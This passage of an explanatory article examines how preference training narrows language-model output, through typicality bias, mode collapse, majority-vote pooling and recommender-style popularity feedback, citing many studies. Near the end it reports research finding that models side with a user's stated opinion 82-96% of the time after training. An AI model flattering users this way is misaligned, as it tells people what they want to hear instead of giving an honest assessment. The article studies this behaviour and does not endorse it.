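Preference training could therefore preserve the proportions among a few similarly probable answers while making unusual answers much less likely. The factor of 33 applies at the theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach. It also assumes that 0.57 measures familiarity alone, but some of it may reflect better writing.

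For a single-token answer, though, the exponent would be 6.7, which would fit the behavior of the model that kept naming California. But the estimate of α comes from answers that were often around 100 tokens long, and nobody has shown that it holds for single words.

Some developers use a form of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so the units match. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes this recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with β set to 5. If the preference data had the same tilt as HelpSteer, γ would be 1 + 0.57/5, or about 1.11, for an answer of any length. For a 200-token answer, that is a stronger pull toward typical text than the 1.03 in the table, even though β is fifty times as large.

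The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, which defines typicality. In practice, developers usually start from the SFT model. The typicality bonus then still favours text that is probable under the base model, but the result isn't simply a sharper version of the starting model, and SFT may already have removed much of the variety.

### Narrowing without biased raters

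Preference training can reduce variety even if raters have no taste for typical text. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty maximises only the average reward. A model that repeats one good joke gets the same average reward as one that alternates between three equally good jokes, so the objective does not favour variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls the resulting loss of variety "distribution collapse". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the objective causes the collapse, and that the usual explanations, too little exploration or too weak a penalty, are incomplete.

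A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, when the penalty is weak, the distribution that maximizes the objective tends to be concentrated. Suppose the first coffee joke really is slightly funnier, and unbiased raters choose it over either of the others 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the joke's odds by about 7.4, raising its probability from 50% to 88%.

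A loss of variety after preference training is therefore weak evidence of a typicality bias. The direction of the change is more informative, because a typicality bias always favours answers that were already probable under the base model, while a real difference in quality can also favour unusual ones.

### When models lose their variety

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when its output becomes less varied. If biased preference data were the main cause, most of the loss of variety should come after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

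Zhang and colleagues ran this test on Tülu 3, a model that Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems, and scored variety as one minus the average similarity in meaning between its answers to the same prompt. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran a broader test on OLMo 3, a later Ai2 model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. Ai2 trained two main versions of the model. Think reasons at length before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

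| Model | How Ai2 chose the preferred answers | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | GPT-4o rated them | 46% | 24% | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 Think | Took a stronger model's answer over a weaker one's | 38% | 34% | 38% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | The same, plus pairs that GPT models judged | 62% | 39% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |

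All three models lost the most variety during SFT, before any preference training. DPO then removed 48% and 37% of the remaining variety in two of them, but only about a tenth in the third, Think.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the SFT data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million answers from only two other models, so it had little variety left for DPO to remove. Ai2 then trained Instruct further from Think's SFT model, using answers from more sources, which restored much of the lost variety before DPO reduced it again. But the two versions also had different preference data, and only Instruct's included pairs judged by GPT models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the SFT data and how much from the preference data.

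Ai2 also trained versions of OLMo 3 with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT, DPO or a KL penalty. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so dropping the penalty doesn't always cause collapse. They were also much less capable, solving 50–61% of the problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 93% for Think.

Losing some of the variety was an improvement, because base models make many different mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers. Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no correct answer, an AI judge preferred the final models' versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. However, 16 stories from a final model were about as varied as 2.6 completely different ones,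 down from 6.9 for the base model.

The wording of those stories became more varied. Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in lexical variety, while their variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A preference for the most probable wording should have made the wording less varied too. The comparison isn't entirely fair because base models often repeat themselves, but it suggests that models converge on ideas more than on stock phrases.

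People supplied almost none of the preferences behind these results. Ai2 used GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3, and for much of OLMo 3's data it treated the stronger model's answer as the better one, without using a judge. The studies can therefore show how much preference training narrows a model, but not how much of the narrowing comes from human taste. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier study of human preferences by Kirk and others, which found that RLHF made summaries less varied. The preferences in that study came from TL;DR, the dataset with the weakest tilt toward typical text in Zhang and colleagues' count. RLHF may therefore narrow a model's output even when raters have little taste for typical text.

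### Was the base model already narrow?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowness comes from pretraining and that SFT mostly reveals it. They took 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from two sizes of Tülu 3 and two of OLMo 3. After SFT, the answers to most questions were already so similar that they read like paraphrases, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more alike. The ranking of questions by how uniform their answers were changed little after SFT (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99). However, the questions came from a set chosen because models were known to give similar answers to them, so DPO may have had less room to narrow the answers than it would in ordinary use.

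To find out what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) contributes, Fortier and colleagues trained Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. They then tested it on five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model had a favourite image for every topic except hope, even though none of the training metaphors concerned these topics or used the images it came to favour.

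They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already used most, that image appeared in 48–92% of its answers. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1–12%. Models didn't learn implausible images at all from one example. A model trained on a comparison of nostalgia to a cupcake from a closed bakery still compared it to a photograph in 46% of its answers. But a model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when the researchers included it five to seven times. Real SFT datasets are also far larger, so they may introduce new habits that a single example can't.

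Base models could be just as repetitive without any further training. When the researchers simply asked Llama's base model to complete a metaphor about time, it gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3's base model compared it to a thief in 85%, and Qwen3's did so in 76%.

This makes it harder to measure how much variety training removes. A base model's variety depends heavily on the prompt, so part of the drop from base to SFT may come from making the model answer like an assistant. The finding also challenges Zhang and colleagues' view that the base model is diverse and preference training narrows it. If the base model already gives one answer 87% of the time in an assistant's context, even an unbiased preference stage that kept those proportions would produce a repetitive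 assistant.

But Fortier and colleagues found that the dominant image sometimes changed between the base model, their SFT model and Meta's finished assistant. Sharpening alone would have kept the same dominant image and made it more common. They also found that an image's frequency in pretraining text wasn't enough to predict which one would dominate. Their experiments covered only metaphors, on five topics.

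Two other studies give mixed results on the later stages. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked open models 96 questions, 20 times each, and compared their answers with those of 105 other models. SFT accounted for most of the convergence in answers. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little, and in Tülu 3 they moved the answers slightly away from those of other models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how strongly Tülu 3 concentrated its probability on one choice for the first token of an answer, and found that every stage, including DPO, increased this concentration. These results are compatible, because a model can become more certain of its own answer without that answer becoming more similar to other models' answers.

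SFT could also pass on raters' tastes indirectly. OLMo 3's SFT data include answers from GPT-4 and other finished assistants, which had already been through preference training. If human ratings made those assistants' writing more typical, OLMo 3 would have learned some of the bias by imitating their answers before its own preference training began. This is less of a problem for the metaphor experiments, because people wrote most of their general examples. The base models' pretraining data may still have included chatbot answers from the web.

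### Does the writing become more typical?

Most of these studies measure how similar a model's answers are to one another. The typicality account predicts more specifically that preference training moves a model's writing toward text to which a base model assigns high probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, come closest to testing this. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. The preference ratings came from GPT-4o for OLMo 2 and from GPT-4 for Zephyr.

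Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then used the base model of the other family to measure the stories' average surprisal, or how unpredictable each token was. Zephyr's stories had 24.9% lower surprisal than its base model's after SFT and 24.0% lower after DPO. For OLMo 2, the reductions were 9.2% after SFT, 7.0% after DPO and 7.7% after the final reinforcement learning. So SFT made the writing more predictable, and preference training did not add to this effect.

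This is evidence against a strong typicality effect in these two pipelines, though not against a weak one. Other things that GPT-4 and GPT-4o rewarded, such as vivid detail, could have made the stories less predictable and hidden a preference for typical text. A small effect would also be hard to detect with only ten prompts.

DPO did change the writing in another way. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how surprising each family's stories were under its final model and its base model. OLMo 2's SFT stories were 0.12 units per token less surprising under the final model than under the base model, and its DPO stories were 0.57 units less surprising. Part of this difference came from a general chatbot style, because the same stories also tended to score as familiar under the other family's trained model. The rest was particular to the family. Preference training may therefore push a model toward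 a house style that isn't especially typical of ordinary text. A measure of typicality based on a base model would miss this narrowing.

### Does the model's taste change too?

A model that writes more predictably might also prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, using it to label preference data would pass that taste on to the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this taste by showing every version 200 pairs of stories from the other family and recording the probability it gave to each story being the better one.

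Between stories of equal length, OLMo 2's base model gave the more predictable one about 6 percentage points more probability for each unit of difference in predictability. This was the only preference for predictable stories that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Training hardly changed it: the figure was 5 points after SFT, 6 after DPO and 7 after the final stage. Zephyr's versions slightly favored the less predictable story at every stage, but this could be due to chance. Training could have increased the preference for predictable stories by at most about 5 points in the pairs that differed most.

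In OLMo 2, the preference seems to come from pretraining, while Zephyr shows no clear preference. But each pair compared stories from two different training stages, and the stories from later stages were more predictable. A judge that preferred later stories for their quality would therefore appear to prefer predictable ones. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, some of the small preferences reversed.

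The result also leaves open whether DPO rewarded typical text. DPO changes how likely a model is to write a given text, but the test measured which story the model judged to be better. A model could learn to write in a certain style without choosing that style when it judges stories.

Training did make every version unreliable when the researchers asked which story was more creative. Zephyr's SFT version picked a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time. All the versions did much better when asked which story was "better", so the wording of the question matters when using such models to label creative writing.

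Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to separate predictability from training stage by producing pairs of stories from Zephyr's final version alone. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, made the writing less predictable but also produced stories that contradicted themselves. Choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories had a similar problem. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and judged the more predictable one better in six.

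Eight pairs and two readers are too few to establish a rule, but the result adds to the doubt about how much of the 0.57 from HelpSteer reflects familiarity, because a model also generated that dataset's answers by random sampling.

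## How pooled judgments favour popular opinions

Some requests have no correct answer, and careful raters will disagree about the replies. Suppose a user asks for the best way to reduce income inequality. One answer argues for a higher minimum wage, and the other argues equally well for more education and job training. If 60% of raters prefer the minimum-wage answer, a model trained on their choices may give that answer almost every time.

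This could happen in three ways. Raters may favour the minimum-wage answer because they have often heard the argument, so it reads easily and sounds true. They may believe that a higher minimum wage is the best policy. Or their votes may fairly reflect opinion, and training then exaggerates the majority view. Only the first is familiarity bias. Either of the first two would explain why 60% of raters chose the answer, while the third would explain why the model gives it far more than 60% of the time. All three can happen at once.

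### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

As with the two films, a 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove what the best policy does with such a gap when there are two possible answers:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β)

Here p(y) is the share of raters who prefer answer y. The proof assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best policy. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, β = 1 leaves the shares at 60% and 40%. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power, and the minimum-wage answer gets 98%. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With an 80% majority and β = 0.1, the model would give the minority's answer in about one in a million responses.

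The result extends to more than two answers if raters' choices fit the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry. p(y) is then the share of raters who like y best. The inequality question comes from Slocum and colleagues, who imagine a survey in which 55% choose the minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the model started out equally likely to give each answer and β were 0.1, it would end up choosing the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

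Starting models usually favour one answer, though. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard RLHF is guaranteed to match the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model has no preference between the answers. The table applies the formula to the 60/40 example with different starting models.

| Starting model gives the majority's answer | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
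|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

A larger β therefore keeps the trained model's proportions closer to the starting model's, which may be very different from the raters'. In the bottom row, the answer most raters prefer remains the less common one at both settings.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preference all but disappears. They show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model, because no reward can make the trained model give an answer that the starting model never gives. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one answer in the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that this is partly because the answers differed in length, so the measurement is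 weak evidence about opinions.

*The One-Word Census* avoids the problem of length by asking for single words. It took about six common answers in each of 96 categories and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. In 56–68% of categories, that answer was also the one 105 other models gave most often, compared with 17% expected by chance. Base models therefore often favour a common answer before any training on human preferences, though the study measured how common answers were among models, not people.

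### What pooled votes leave out

A reward model's input doesn't include who cast each vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from that input. It proves that a reward model trained on votes with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

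The Borda count can rank another option above the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank the minimum wage first, training second and basic income last, while the other 40% rank training first, basic income second and the minimum wage last. The minimum wage gets 60% of the vote against each alternative, for an average of 60%. Training gets 40% against the minimum wage and 100% against basic income, for an average of 70%. The reward model would score training highest, although most raters prefer the minimum wage to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count.

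Pooling can therefore favour a widely acceptable second choice over the most popular first choice. The outcome also depends on which answers raters compare. Without basic income as an option, the minimum wage would have won.

Votes also record which answer a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and ten points better for the other 20%. The answer would improve by 1.2 points on average but lose 80% of comparisons, and training at β = 0.1 would almost eliminate the information.

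Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. But they show that when disagreement comes from random error, the reward model does rank answers by their average value under mild conditions, provided the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. They warn against simply giving strong preferences more weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

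### Objectives that keep the proportions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the trained model match the raters' split. Their answer replaces the KL penalty with the model's own log-probability:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ]

The average of −log π is the entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. They prove that this is the only suitable penalty, apart from extra terms that don't change the best policy. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, that training finds the optimum, and that raters' choices fit the Plackett-Luce model. In the 60/40 example, the best policy would give the majority's answer 60% of the time from any starting point.

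The new objective leaves out the starting model, even though that model helps keep the text readable. There are far more meaningless strings than sensible answers, so if each meaningless string gets a little probability, together they can outweigh the sensible answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with this objective, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They then applied the matching penalty only to text to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

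The improvement is hard to interpret as fairness to minority opinions because the researchers compared the trained models with a reward model, not with people. With β at 1, the Llama model trained this way also had lower entropy than the standard one (0.79 against 1.05), so matching the reward model more closely didn't make its output more varied.

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but separate two jobs that the KL penalty does at once. One is to keep the model's answers varied, and the other is to keep them close to what the starting model would write. Their objective gives each job its own weight:

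maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + λ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model writes text that is probable under the starting model. (Slocum and colleagues write α for λ, but this α is unrelated to the typicality weight.) Setting λ equal to β gives standard RLHF. For two answers, the best policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/λ) × p^(1/λ), so at λ = 1, if the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's answer exactly 60% of the time. An uneven start also has less influence than under the standard objective. With λ still at 1 and β at 0.1, a starting model that gives the majority's answer 10% of the time leads to a trained model that gives it 55% of the time, compared with 87% under the standard objective.

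Slocum and colleagues found that answer quality declined as λ rose, and that their method worked best somewhere between the standard objective and full proportionality. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but the extra variety helped on hard problems when the model could make many attempts.

### When the majority should win

Following the majority makes sense when a question has a correct answer. If 40% of raters misjudge a calculation, the model should not get it wrong 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Where it is, giving the majority extra weight removes noise, much as a vote among several raters would. Xiao and colleagues agree, and want their model to match the split among raters only on questions of opinion or taste.

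The case for trusting the majority is strongest when raters' errors are independent. It fails for popular misconceptions, which many raters share because they have heard the same false claim. Preference data also doesn't mark which questions have a correct answer, so the training algorithm treats a 60/40 split over a calculation the same as one over the minimum wage.

Even for matters of opinion, giving each view as often as raters favour it may not be the best aim. A user who asks about inequality once would get a single view, picked at random. An answer that explains several views could serve her better.

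### Training on a known mix of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on controlled mixtures of opinion. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and wrote 25 rewordings of each question. They then built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

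The researchers trained three base models with SFT, followed in some cases by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt), or both. On questions that the training covered, every combination exaggerated the imbalance in the data, though the effect was weakest when GRPO came last. On other questions, the models moved toward the more common side, but by less. Having the models reason before answering brought their opinions close to the mix in the data.

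Raters' tastes played no part in these experiments, so familiarity bias among raters can't explain the exaggeration. The KL penalty can't fully explain it either, because SFT alone also exaggerated the imbalance, when in principle it should reproduce the mix in its training data. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used each model's full probabilities, so the exaggeration doesn't come only from counting the most probable answer, which would make a small lean look large.

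A second experiment fits the theory better. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama models a lean toward one party, then trained them further on a balanced mix. More SFT removed the lean, but DPO left it almost unchanged. The formula predicts this result for DPO, because a 50/50 split produces no reward gap and so preserves the starting proportions. DPO removed a strong lean only when the other party's opinions had a clear majority in the data. Smaller models trained on the first models' answers also acquired their leanings, even when none of those answers were to explicit opinion questions.

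### Whose opinions do models favour?

Concern about this goes back at least to 2023. According to Xiao and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. Liu and colleagues took their questions from OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' survey collection.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used OpinionQA to audit seven open reward models from 2023. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Telling them to answer as a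 member of a particular group had little effect.

The audit shows whose opinions the reward models resemble, but not whether an opinion scores higher because it is popular. The method may also account for some of the ranking, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally will most resemble a group whose members disagree widely, whatever they believe. A more direct test would measure how often the most popular survey answer gets the highest score.

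*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers expressed traditional values and others secular ones, or emphasised security rather than personal freedom. People's choices varied widely within each country but centred on the balanced answers. The English answers of 21 finished language models nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, rather than simply repeating the most popular values. Their range covered only 41% of people's scores. An AI judge that was 80–91% accurate on labelled examples classified the models' answers, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a consistent lean.

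The same study found that the choice of answers shown to raters can exclude some preferences before anyone votes. Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several answers from a model, and those answers tend to express similar values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one. A rater who would have preferred a traditional answer usually can't vote for one, so even fair pooling would miss her preference. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60% of the sets included a traditional one.

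*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their finished versions, which had been through all their later training. The models answered 59 survey questions about economics as if they were members of the public. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between their answers and the real ones was 0.25–0.27 for the base models and 0.37–0.46 for the finished ones. Answers spread evenly over all the options would also have scored 0.27, but on a second measure, which treats neighbouring options as closer together, the base models nearly always did better than an even spread.

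The finished models still had the information. When asked to estimate the percentages directly, two of the three did better than their base versions. When imitating groups such as Democrats and Republicans, they also exaggerated the differences between them about twofold. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open which stage of training narrows the answers. The distances they measured also don't show whether the answers moved toward the majority, because a model that always gave a minority view would score badly too.

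### Separating agreement from familiarity

If raters reward answers that agree with them, what a model learns depends on whether it can see their views. When a user states her opinion, the model can learn to side with her, even against the majority. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured this on questions about language technology, philosophy and politics, where siding with the user half the time would be neutral. Three base models sided with the user 71–72% of the time. After DPO, the rate was 82% for OLMo 3 7B and 92% for Tülu 3 8B. These increases include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, and AI models supplied many of the preferences, so they don't measure what human raters reward. The third model, SmolLM3, had reached 96% before any preference training.

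When the prompt doesn't reveal the user's opinion, the model can only learn which view its raters prefer most often, and that view may be unpopular elsewhere. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) studies this possibility by applying DPO to artificial feedback built from Democrats' and Republicans' answers to 500 divisive survey questions. If each party's supporters rate a different chatbot, each chatbot would learn different popular opinions.

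To separate agreement from familiarity, researchers could ask raters for their own opinions, then have them compare equally well-argued answers on opposite sides. If only agreement matters, raters with majority and minority views should favour their own side equally often. If minority raters choose the opposing answer more often than majority raters do, something besides agreement is influencing them, perhaps familiarity or the belief that a widely held view is probably right. Showing some raters the less popular argument beforehand, as in the film-title test proposed earlier, could help to distinguish these two explanations.

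Community Alignment, the public dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their study, would allow a rougher test. It has 233,319 comparisons, and half of the annotators made 67 or more. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could estimate an annotator's values from some of her choices, then check whether she picks popular answers in the rest more often than those values predict. Popular answers may also be better written, so finding no such tendency would be more informative than finding one.

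## What recommender systems show about popularity

Recommender systems on film and music services had problems with popularity bias long before chatbots did. These systems suggest what to watch or hear next, and they learn from records of what users rated, bought or clicked. A system has popularity bias if it chooses popular items more often than accuracy or the user's taste warrants. For example, it might recommend *Groundhog Day* to everyone instead of only to people who love Hollywood comedies.

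### People rate what they come across

A recommender's records cover only items that users found or the system showed them. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured how unrepresentative the ratings in such records are. In 2006 they asked users of Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. They then compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the users had already chosen to give songs in the pool. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. People who rated the same song both times mostly gave it similar ratings, so harsher judgment doesn't explain the difference.

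In a survey, 94% of users said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about. But every song in the pool had at least 500 ratings, so the study couldn't show what happens to very obscure ones.

An obscure item can be excellent and still collect few ratings, because few people come across it. The system then has less data on it and recommends it less, so even fewer people come across it. A popular item collects more ratings and is recommended more, which brings it still more attention.

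Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this loop with a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender and gave every simulated user a list of films. Users were more likely to pick films near the top, and the researchers added each choice to the data with an estimated rating. They tried three algorithms. One matched users with similar tastes, one learned to rank films, and one recommended the most popular films a user hadn't seen. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, while the number of different films recommended fell.

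The loop affected women more than men. Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes drifted further from where they started, even though their actual tastes didn't change. The drift was probably larger because the system kept recommending films that men had rated.

This result depends on how the simulated users behave. They choose by position on the list and never turn down a film because it looks bad, so nothing can correct an early mistake. Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for the speed of the loop:

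new average popularity = old average + K × θ / (D + K)

D is the number of ratings already in the data, K is the number added in a round, and θ is how much more popular the recommended items are than the rated ones. With a million old ratings and one new rating per user, the average popularity of rated items moves by 0.6% of θ in the first round, and by about 11% over 20 rounds if θ stays the same. A large archive of old ratings therefore slows the feedback loop. A developer who trained each new chatbot mainly on fresh comparisons would not have that protection.

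### Does visible popularity change what people choose?

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with real people in Music Lab, an online study reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. A random fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided this larger group into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts, starting at zero.

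In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for visitors who saw the counts. The table uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. The coefficients come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reanalysed the data.

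| | Random grid | Sorted column |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality with counts hidden | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality with counts shown | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Downloads per 100 listens, counts hidden | 29 | 39 |
| Downloads per 100 listens, counts shown | 30 | 40 |

Showing download counts made popular songs more popular in all eight worlds of both experiments. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads when counts were hidden, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The grid experiment isolates the effect of popularity better, because in the sorted column a popular song also got a better position on the screen.

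Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they liked a song enough to download it. Their direct evidence is weak because it comes from visitors who saw no counts. Among those visitors, a song's chance of being tried was unrelated to its chance of being downloaded afterwards. The researchers also simulated a market in which counts affected only what people tried, and its inequality was close to that of the real market (0.40 against 0.35 for the grid, 0.52 against 0.51 for the column). The last two rows of the table also fit their account, since listeners downloaded songs at almost the same rate with or without the counts, but an average rate could hide a shift from unpopular songs to popular ones.

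This matters for preference data because a rater is given both answers instead of choosing which to try. If popularity worked only by attracting attention, it would have little influence on her. But a visible score can also be followed by more approval of something people have already opened. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and others on more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. Comments that started with one artificial upvote were more likely to get further upvotes. Part of the reason was that more people voted on them, so the result doesn't isolate an effect on judgment.

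Options falsely presented as popular can also become popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people, researchers reversed the popularity ranking of songs, and most songs then moved toward their false position. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could still catch up, because some people ignore the ranking and choose it on its merits, which encourages others to follow. Raters normally see no download counts or scores, but they bring their own knowledge of what is famous. Music Lab used unknown bands, so it can't show how strongly that knowledge affects choices.

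### Correcting for what people saw

If a system knows how likely each user was to see each item, it can correct for unequal exposure. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted a method from medical statistics called inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a given outcome gets into the data, and each recorded outcome counts in inverse proportion to it:

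estimated total = sum of (recorded outcome / propensity)

Suppose a service with 10,000 users shows *Groundhog Day* to 8,000 of them, chosen at random, and *Mirror for a Hero* to a random 200. Half of the first group like their film, as do 60% of the second. The service records 4,000 likes for *Groundhog Day* and 120 for *Mirror for a Hero*, so the famous film looks 33 times as well liked. Dividing these counts by the propensities of 0.8 and 0.02 gives 5,000 and 6,000, the numbers of users who would have liked each film if everyone had seen both.

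A recommender can use the same weights in training, so a mistake about a rarely rated item counts for more. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on the Yahoo ratings by training on songs that users had chosen to rate and evaluating on randomly selected songs. Weighting cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On ratings of coats by 290 online workers, the error fell much less, from 1.20 to 1.09.

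The method needs accurate propensities. If the service wrongly assumed that 4% of users had seen *Mirror for a Hero*, the estimate would fall to 3,000 likes, and *Groundhog Day* would come out ahead. That is still closer to the truth than the raw counts, and in Schnabel and colleagues' tests even poor propensity estimates did no worse than ignoring the problem. But *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls setting propensities a major challenge. A common shortcut is to calculate an item's propensity from its popularity. This would penalise a film that became popular because viewers recommended it to their friends.

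Weighting is also unreliable for rarely seen items. If only 20 people had seen *Mirror for a Hero*, each like would count as 500, and chance alone would typically shift the estimate by about 1,100, enough to hide its lead. Developers often cap the largest weights (clipping), which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias. Weighting can't correct for an item that has no chance of being shown. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) notes that the item's weight would be infinite, and that this happens in systems that never recommend the same item to a user twice.

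The example also depends on the service choosing viewers at random. If the 200 viewers had sought out a Soviet drama themselves, they would probably like it more than other people would, and dividing by 0.02 would greatly exaggerate its appeal. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a company has access to everything that determined its own past recommendations, so it can in principle adjust for those factors. The company has no such record of why people look for a film themselves.

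### Preference training on a recommender's records

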